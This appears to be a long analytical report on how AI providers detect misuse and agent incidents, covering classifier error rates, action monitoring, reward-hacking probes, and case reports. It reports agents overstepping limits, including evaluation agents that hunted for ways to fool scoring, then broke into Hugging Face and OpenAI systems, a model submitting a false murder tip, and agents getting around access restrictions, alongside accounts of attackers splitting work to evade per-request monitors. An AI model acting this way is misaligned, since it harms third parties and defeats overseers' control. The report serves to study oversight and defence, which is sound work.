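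Grouping flags by account helps detect persistent misuse. If each harmless conversation had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a user who had ten in a day would have about a 0.4% chance of two or more flags, while a criminal with ten harmful conversations would almost certainly get at least two. But false flags are not independent. A security researcher whose work regularly resembles an attack may be flagged every day, and would then look more like the criminal than like the average user.

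The rarity of harm also makes recall hard to measure. In the example, the detector misses 220 harmful conversations among the 989,230 it does not flag. A reviewer reading unflagged conversations at random would have to read about 4,500, on average, to find one. This makes it tempting to treat a stronger classifier's labels as the truth, even though they can be wrong.

### Judging actions instead of text

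Some harm is easier to recognise from an agent's actions than from what anyone wrote. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that deleted branches of code on a shared server because it misinterpreted an instruction. The instruction was harmless and the agent meant to help, so only the command itself could reveal the problem. Auto mode's classifier is designed mainly to catch such overeager actions and honest mistakes, though it can also block actions caused by prompt injection or misalignment.

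The classifier checks only some actions. Tools that only read files run automatically, as do edits inside the user's project, which the user can usually reverse, and actions that the user's narrower rules already permit. Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to a model that first outputs a yes or no on whether to block the action. If the output is to block, the model evaluates the case again, reasoning step by step.

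The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. These are withheld because an agent might argue persuasively that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and a web page might contain an attacker's instructions. Withholding both also improved accuracy in Anthropic's tests. In self-assessment, by contrast, the model receives the full context, including whatever misled it the first time.

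Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 cases, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. In the budget meeting example, it might identify that the agent was about to cancel a weekly series but treat "move the meeting" as permission.

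A false alarm does less harm here than in most monitoring, because the classifier tells the agent why it blocked the action and the agent usually finds another way. But agents take so many actions that false alarms are still common. At a rate of 0.4%, a 45-minute turn with 540 actions would include about two false alarms. Anthropic notes that at Gusto, one of its customers, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the same 0.4% rate, a session of 40 harmless actions would have a 15% chance of at least one false block, so the 10% figure alone does not show that the classifier prevented any harm.

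Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 11% |
| Anthropic's real overeager actions | 17% |
| Stress test with vague and far-reaching tasks | 81% |

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models for safety, inserted attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, which suggests that it had learned more than the specific examples. Anthropic warns against reading the 7%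 as the miss rate for real traffic.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of auto mode that used 128 versions of four routine tasks, such as restarting a service. The versions differed in how clear the instruction was, how much the agent could affect, and how risky the setting was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 253 actions, and another Claude model, with some human checking, judged that 142 of them should have been blocked. Auto mode blocked 27 of these. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, or 20%.

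The published percentages can be used to calculate coverage and recall separately. Of the 142 dangerous actions, 91 reached the classifier (64% coverage), and it blocked 27 of those (30% recall). The other 51 dangerous actions (36%) went ahead without reaching the classifier because the rules treated them as safe, so even a perfect classifier would have missed them.

BestHub points out that these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tests used different data. The stress test concentrates on ambiguous requests, where even people might disagree about what the user had authorised. Its results are useful as a warning about how the detector behaves when users are vague, but they are a poor estimate of the average miss rate.

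Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test the same safeguards against prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are clearer evidence that reviewing actions helps. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on. OpenAI released a newer version of that reviewer before Anthropic published the results.

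### Detecting what an agent does not write

An agent can also take an acceptable-looking action for an unacceptable reason. For example, an agent that changes a test file may be fixing the test or cheating on it. Getting a high score without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, built probes to detect it. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the behaviour, and the company says its probes can detect reward hacking efficiently and in real time.

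Such probes may become more important as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in writing. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A probe reads a model's internal numbers, which can mean something different in a new model, so the provider has to train and test the probe again for each release. A deployer who sees only the model's text cannot run a probe.

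### Known harms and new ones

Every test described here covers only harms chosen in advance. Cunningham and colleagues tested eight weapons questions, and Kramár and colleagues tested cyberattacks. Neither result is strong evidence of how well the same methods would detect investment fraud. Even within one kind of harm, small changes to an attack can make it harder to detect. Google's improved probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks but 42.5% of attacks that a model had rewritten.

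Developers can test whether a detector catches new harms by leaving a known harm out of its training. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic did this for self-assessment, removing all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud. Recall on the missing category barely fell, and stayed above 80% for fraud. This is much better evidence that self-assessment can catch new harms than a test on familiar categories would be. It also shows an advantage over a probe trained on a fixed set of labels.

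But fraud was new only relative to the assessment training. Claude, like any model trained on the web, had presumably read a great deal about it already. A harm that nobody has described yet would be a harder test, especially one that depends on agents and tools that did not exist when the model was trained. Since June, self-assessment has found misuse that Anthropic's other detectors missed, so it can detect some unfamiliar cases, but there is no count of those it failed to detect.

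### What false flags cost

Some people get far more false flags than others, which an average false-positive rate does not show. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14% of harmless security questions. The improved probe flagged 6.7% of those security questions. At that rate, a security engineer who asked 20 of them in a day would have about a 75% chance of at least one false flag.

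*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the AI company Scale, argues that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. It therefore counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure of the model. If a detector stops an engineer from finding a weakness in a hospital's network, an attacker may find it first. A provider that blocks too many defenders may also push them toward less restrictive models that nobody monitors. On 1,849 misuse prompts, the leading open-weight model gave a forbidden response 44% of the time, compared with under 1% for the two best closed models.

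Detectors also flag harmless questions about biology. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade instead of a normal response, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic soon fixed that case and said it was working on others.

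Many of these false flags are deliberate. Anthropic says its classifiers block a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests because these are close to dangerous ones, and that it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Such a margin can be reasonable when a single missed case could help someone build a weapon, but it is harder to justify for spam, where a missed case does little damage and an honest customer may lose a day's work to a false flag.

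Safeguards can also hinder safety research. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objects to one that makes Claude less effective at helping to develop the most advanced language models. The boundary between that work and other AI research is blurry, and many safety researchers work close to it. Users can rephrase a question or appeal after a refusal, but they may believe a worse answer if they get no notice.

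## Reports of misuse that providers caught

Detector tests use prepared examples, but providers also publish reports of misuse with real victims. The best known describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. These reports are good evidence of what agents have done for attackers and of how late a provider can notice, but much weaker evidence of how much misuse providers catch.

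### An espionage campaign run mostly by agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. By Anthropic's count, the group directed Claude Code at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, although CyberScoop reported at least 30 breaches.

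People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while agents did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to 10 minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person's part took five to 20 minutes. At those ratios, one person could in principle supervise about two dozen such jobs at once. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that as recently as March of the same year, attackers had been copying and pasting from a chatbot.

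Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days its investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, warned affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. The company published its report in November. Those ten days cover only the response, and nobody outside the company can calculate how long detection took because it gave no start date for the campaign.

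Anthropic's bans took Claude away from the group, and its warnings gave victims a chance to remove the intruders, which only the victims could do. Neither measure prevented the successful intrusions or the data theft that followed. There is also evidence that the group gave other teams its access to the victims' networks, and those teams could continue without Claude.

The group apparently failed to breach about 25 of its targets, and it is unclear how much monitoring contributed to this. Some may have escaped because Anthropic banned the accounts in time. Others may have had good defences or benefited from Claude's mistakes.

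Other organisations could not use the report to check whether they had been victims too. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that the report contained no technical indicators, such as which computers the attacks came from. Anthropic's later reports include such indicators for many cases.

### What 832 banned accounts show

A single campaign can't show whether misuse is becoming more serious. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for a trend in 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Anthropic investigated and banned other accounts too, but the paper doesn't give the total.

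For each account, they summarised the activity and matched it to the catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components:

- the threat posed by the person or group behind the account
- how much the model contributed to the harm they sought
- the actual or potential impact

Security analysts often multiply such components, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Someone who had built working malware but had not yet attacked anyone would then score zero. Guru and colleagues wanted to find such people early, so they added the components together instead. Their score therefore measures how concerning a case is rather than the chance that an attack will succeed.

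The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves, but the kind of work changed. Attackers asked for less help with writing malware and phishing, and more help with exploring networks they had already entered and copying data from them.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Changes in the sample could also contribute, because the share of riskier accounts can rise even if their number doesn't. If Anthropic selected 50 riskier accounts in each half of the study, but the number of low-risk accounts it selected fell from 100 to 39, the riskier share would rise from 33% to 56%. The study also treats each account as a separate actor, although one person may hold several. A propagandist in Bangladesh whom Anthropic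 banned in a different investigation had 29 accounts.

The shift toward work inside victims' networks makes a real increase more plausible, but the evidence for that shift comes from the same selected accounts. The shift would also appear if the detector had become better at recognising this work.

The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk score, explaining only about 7% of the variation. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration, meaning that GTG-1002 had agents link many stages of an attack and decide the next step without waiting for a person.

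This is a reasonable explanation, but it relies heavily on one case, GTG-1002, which also broke into government systems, and the score counts impact directly. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a victim's network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, but the scoring also gives particular weight to this kind of activity, which accounts for some of the gap.

### Detectors that examine one request at a time

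If orchestration makes an attacker dangerous, a detector that examines requests one at a time is likely to miss the danger. GTG-1002 divided its work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. A security company testing a customer's network might make any one of the same requests.

Misuse other than hacking can also look like ordinary use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as thousands of people. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 users received messages from these characters, while the apps advertised that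 everyone on them was human. The instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but Claude stayed in character. Self-assessment might flag such conversations afterwards, but not the many in which nothing seemed wrong.

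Combining weak signals can help providers detect misuse. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of a harmless user's requests and only 1.5% of an attacker's, because each of the attacker's tasks looks routine. A single flag is then almost worthless as evidence. But after 20,000 requests, the harmless user would have about 200 flags and the attacker about 300, a gap much larger than the chance variation of about 14 flags. An agent making three requests a second would reach 20,000 in under two hours.

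An agent's speed can help the provider as well as the attacker, because it can reveal that the activity is automated. At its peak, GTG-1002 made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which no person typing could match. But an attacker who divides the work among many accounts makes it harder for the provider to combine the signs of misuse it has flagged.

Anthropic has begun to build detectors for these patterns. Guru and colleagues describe work on signals to detect long sequences of autonomous steps and agents that change direction on their own during an attack. MITRE's catalogue has no entries for such behaviour yet, which makes it harder for companies to compare what they find. On its most capable models, Anthropic also blocks some prohibited requests immediately, such as requests for ransomware. Defenders who need help with work that attackers also do can apply for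 access through a verification programme.

### Three hours and three weeks

The cases in the September report date from December 2025 to August 2026, and several indicate how fast a provider would have to respond. One involves criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of that work.

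During their intrusions, the criminals also stole API keys, the credentials that identify a deployer's software to an AI provider. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain during that time. The key's owner paid for the computing, and the activity appeared in the provider's records as the owner's.

These two periods call for different kinds of monitoring. A nightly review has a one-in-eight chance of running during a three-hour intrusion, and a person would still have to read the result and act on it, so only blocking monitoring is likely to be fast enough. Over three weeks, the same review would run about 21 times, so after-the-fact monitoring could have protected some of the later victims if it had recognised that someone other than the customer was using the key.

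Anthropic does not explain why this took so long. One likely reason is that providers usually trust an account more when the customer has an established history, and a thief who uses the customer's key benefits from that trust. The customer may be better able to notice the misuse, since its bill will include work that its staff never requested.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking political activist spent a month using stolen keys to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist gained internal access to at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. The stolen data included party donors' details and about 140,000 records with people's political opinions. The activist combined it with data from earlier leaks and published a service that let anyone search by name for people connected with a political movement.

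Anthropic's ban may have protected other organisations, but it could not make that information private again. The case supports the company's argument that one person with agents can now run a campaign that used to require a team. It doesn't show how often lone attackers succeed, because those who achieved little are less likely to appear in a report on the most notable cases.

### What continues after a ban

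Some harm continues because the agent has already built something that works without it. According to Anthropic, a consultant probably based in Bamako used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can also compile a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order.

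Anthropic closed the consultant's only Claude subscription. The surveillance continued because the platform runs on local computers with its own AI models. The consultant lost Claude's help with programming, which may delay repairs and new features. But Anthropic can't switch the platform off, or tell from its records what the intelligence service does with the dossiers.

Banning another surveillance developer seems to have achieved more. In June 2026, Anthropic closed an account that was building a system to classify social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, population group and political leaning. Anthropic linked the work to S2T, a commercial intelligence vendor. The ban came while the system was still in a pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that the vendor had used the later stages of its surveillance against real people. The vendor can still finish the product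 with another model or its own programmers.

Banned users may also come back. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that might help vaccine development but might also make the virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, as intended.

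Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the platform's operator regained access within days. The operator also changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to models with less restrictive safeguards. Anthropic says the virus research continued and Claude later helped edit its written results. The company does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It now argues that providers need to verify who their users are for work like this, which can serve medicine or weapons, because a classifier cannot reliably judge a scientist's intent from technical questions.

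Anthropic describes every case as "disrupted", which its section on weapons defines as banning every account it could link to the people involved. One group in that section, based in northern Yemen, had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and had test-fired one, apparently without success. Anthropic has evidence that before the ban the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. A count of disrupted operations therefore measures how many groups lost accounts, and some of the operations may have continued.

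### OpenAI's bans of influence operations

OpenAI's reports have similar strengths and weaknesses. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* announced bans on accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Both campaigns hid behind people or organisations that appeared independent.

Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, and they used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

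The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The articles OpenAI found appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the campaign ran for about 15 months. OpenAI's detection delay may have been shorter, because the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start.

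OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian campaign received a 5, the highest rating of any campaign OpenAI has disrupted. The Iranian articles received a 4, and a separate effort to post social media comments received a 2. OpenAI cautions that the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their internal reports exaggerate their success.

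Anthropic's September report uses the same scale. It describes nine influence operations and rates eight of them:

| Breakout rating | Anthropic's cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 |

Influence operations often fail even when no provider intervenes, and a campaign that nobody reads will receive a 1 or a 2 whether or not anyone bans its accounts. The low ratings alone therefore don't show that Anthropic catches these campaigns before they find an audience. In several cases it apparently did, since a provider can see a campaign while its operators are still planning it, whereas a social network usually sees only the finished posts. The operation that Anthropic left unrated involved Russian state media, whose established channels already had audiences.

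The OpenAI cases are also less relevant to agents than they may seem. In most of the Russian activity, OpenAI saw the operators using ChatGPT to write reports to a superior rather than to create campaign material. The company says both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. People still recruited the staff, and human editors published the articles. Losing ChatGPT would inconvenience such a campaign, whereas the dating apps depended on Claude for most of their characters.

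### Only caught cases appear

Every case described here is one that a provider noticed, so the number of cases does not show how many were missed. A provider that caught 80% of 50 serious operations in a year would have 40 cases to report and would have missed 10. A provider that caught 10% of 400 would also have 40 cases, and could publish an identical report, but would have missed 360.

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, or one a month on average. A rise in that rate would be as hard to interpret as the rise in banned accounts.

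Caught cases also make detection look faster than it is. If half of all operations took one month to discover and the other half took two years, a report on operations that began in the past year would contain only the one-month cases. Their average detection delay would be one month, while the true average would be over a year. The three weeks with a stolen key may therefore be a fairly short delay, since the operations that take longest to discover have yet to appear in any report.

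Providers then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its case studies are the most notable and novel examples it has found, not typical misuse. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and the September report describes fewer than 50 cases. A provider has reasons to prefer cases that make its investigators look effective, and perhaps cases that make its models look powerful. It may also leave out details that would help other attackers or expose a victim.

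Anthropic publishes some of its failures. In one case, Claude refused to write a report for Chinese security officials but, after further prompting, named ten private citizens for the authorities to target. In another, it complied with a surveillance operation over many sessions without any intervention. Including these cases makes the report more credible than a list of successes would be, but they don't give a failure rate.

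Some cases came to light only because outsiders noticed them. Anthropic investigated two of the nine influence operations it reported after receiving tips, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and one from OpenAI. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian fraud ring after a lead from WhatsApp (*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026). Sharing information clearly helps, but it also means that a provider's list of cases overstates what its own monitoring can find.

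Tips from outsiders could help estimate how much monitoring misses. Suppose journalists and other companies reported 20 operations to a provider, and the provider had already found 12 of them itself. If outsiders and the provider find operations independently, this suggests that the provider catches about 60% of all operations. In practice, both probably notice the clumsiest operations first, so the true figure would be lower. Providers could publish both counts without revealing anything about their detectors.

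Another way to reduce selection bias is to define a group of users in advance and examine all of their activity. Anthropic did something like this when it reviewed 30 days of use linked to institutions in hostile states. It found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, though some could have had harmful uses. This shows typical use better than a handful of alarming cases would, but the review excluded users whom Anthropic had not linked to those institutions.

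Selection bias matters less when a single case is enough to settle a question. One intrusion shows that an attacker with agents can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours, and one surveillance platform shows that a ban may leave the harm in place. A provider can use such cases to set response-time requirements without knowing how common they are.

### Why the most protected models have so few cases

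In almost all of the September cases, attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or on the Mythos models, which have its strongest safeguards. The only misuse of any kind that it reported on these models was one case of illicit distillation, in which another company trains its own model on Claude's responses without permission.

The safeguards probably helped limit the harm. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up after the safeguards degraded its results. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help.

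In both examples, people also moved to other models. Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Safeguards still reduce the danger if they force an attacker to use a much less capable model. But if a rival's model is just as good, or an open-weight model is good enough, they mostly move the harm to where Anthropic can't monitor it.

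Attackers also had less opportunity to misuse these models. Mythos is not available to the general public, and Fable 5 came out in June, so it was available for at most three of the nine months the report covers. Investigations take time, so some misuse from the summer may not have been ready to publish by September. Criminals who already had a working system built on Opus may have seen no reason to change it. That explanation has limits, though, because a customer of one unauthorised reseller used the recent Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus.

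Fable had so little exposure that an absence of cases could also be partly luck. The report describes nearly 40 cases, not counting distillation. If Fable had handled 5% of the relevant activity and misuse were as common on Fable as on other models, there would be about a 15% chance that none of those cases involved it.

Finally, there may be misuse of Fable that Anthropic has not found. The people most able to get past strong safeguards may also be the best at avoiding notice, and Anthropic cannot review exchanges it does not store. Anthropic said it found no malicious cyber activity, but it may have missed some.

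Anthropic could test these explanations with data it already has. If the same detectors found similar rates of misuse per million exchanges on Fable and Opus, limited exposure would explain most of the difference. If Fable's rate were much lower, the company could check how many banned accounts had tried Fable first and moved to Opus after a refusal. That would show how many attackers the safeguards turned away, though not how many of them then used another company's model.

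## Incidents that were noticed late

AI companies took between about a week and more than six months to notice the incidents described here, even though most of the agents left detailed records on systems those companies controlled. Nobody intended any harm in these incidents, whereas attackers have reasons to hide what they are doing.

A provider can respond late to an incident for three reasons: no monitor covered the activity, a monitor examined it but missed the harm, or someone noticed the harm but no one acted in time. These failures of coverage, recall and timely response each need a different remedy.

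### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. They ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the purpose was to find out what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for what followed was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

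METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task asked for help through a service that all the agents shared. More than 50 agents joined this improvised message board within a few hours, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July. They soon worked out how to produce the right flags without breaking into anything. But they wrongly assumed that the scoring software would reject a flag if the agent had cheated to get it, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool the software. On 11 July, this work led to the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents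 took part, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

None of it improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the test never checked how an agent had found its flag. OpenAI also found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. On these tasks, agents that might have stopped if the task had been easier kept trying more extreme methods.

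The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Between 13 and 19 July, agents broke further into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

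### From the first message to the alarm

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and publicly disclosed it on 16 July, five days after the attack began. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, for unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's own systems. Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

By then the attack had largely died down. METR found that activity on the message board peaked on 11 July and fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI did not begin stopping the remaining runs until 19 July. Stopping them may have reduced the damage to OpenAI's own cluster, but it came too late to prevent most of the damage at Hugging Face.

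OpenAI already had a monitor that might have reacted sooner. It reads an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes down as it works. OpenAI was running it on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. So the main cause of delay from 8 to 19 July was that nothing was monitoring what the agents wrote and did, although ordinary security tools were monitoring the computers they ran on.

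According to OpenAI, its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One called the use of a leaked credential against Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" but continued. However, OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitor's recall for this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind of incident.

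OpenAI's estimate also assumes somebody would have acted on the page, and the events of the spring cast doubt on that. Agents in a training run left their first message on the shared service on 12 May and reached the internet without permission by 26 May. An internal team saw both behaviours in late May. On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed the service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, blocked one route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which unintentionally erased the message board. The response leaders did not know that the board had existed or why it mattered, so the evaluations resumed. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July.

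About seven weeks passed between the team's observation and the alert of 19 July because nobody acted on a warning. Singh reaches the same conclusion in an account of the case.

OpenAI has since begun requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Previously, work continued while people were unsure about a warning. Now the most severe alerts page a researcher or security engineer, who is expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

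Agents can still do a lot in thirty minutes. If 700 agents each acted once every five seconds, they would take about 250,000 actions before the deadline. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut down the activity automatically.

Most of the evidence on monitoring comes from OpenAI itself. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate its main findings, but Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, notes that the independent investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards or the message boards of May and June. METR can confirm what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but not why OpenAI took so long to notice.

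METR's work also gives an idea of what late detection costs, since a provider that stops an incident in its first hour has far less material to read. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of computing, or about $300 per transcript, although some of it went on experiments. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

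### A false tip about a murder

A smaller incident in the same month went unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
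- getting around limits on Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considers these behaviours much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier, and says they had minimal real-world effects. Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the behaviour occurred in internal use as well as in tests.

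In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic sells to the public, had to make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in a Philadelphia police form asking for information about an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page did not contain a description.

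Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not prohibited submitting forms in general. A detector that checked the form submission against this list could easily have allowed it, since a few polite sentences do not look destructive. Recognising the harm required knowing that the form went to homicide investigators and that the model had not witnessed anything.

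Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says it was in the company's own test logs. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip because the notification had gone to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

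The tip did little harm, but not because of Anthropic's monitoring. If the notification had reached a detective, the police could have spent more than two months looking for a witness who did not exist. The nine days between Anthropic's discovery and its call would also have mattered, since only the police could have stopped the investigation.

There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic ignored an earlier warning. That leaves two possible causes: either nothing was monitoring this test for such behaviour, or a monitor examined the run and missed the problem. The dates fit both, and Anthropic's response suggests that it could not rely on its monitoring in either case. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

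The change limits what the agents can do until the company has evidence that monitoring works. It should prevent another false tip from an internal evaluation, whatever caused the delay. It also makes testing less realistic, because an agent that never uses a live website in a test may first use one while working for a customer.

### Searching old records

Anthropic found its more serious incidents by reviewing old records. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found the three cases of unauthorized access that it disclosed on 30 July during this review. In each case, the instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet connection. Claude did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the test, and it treated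 real companies' systems as part of the exercise.

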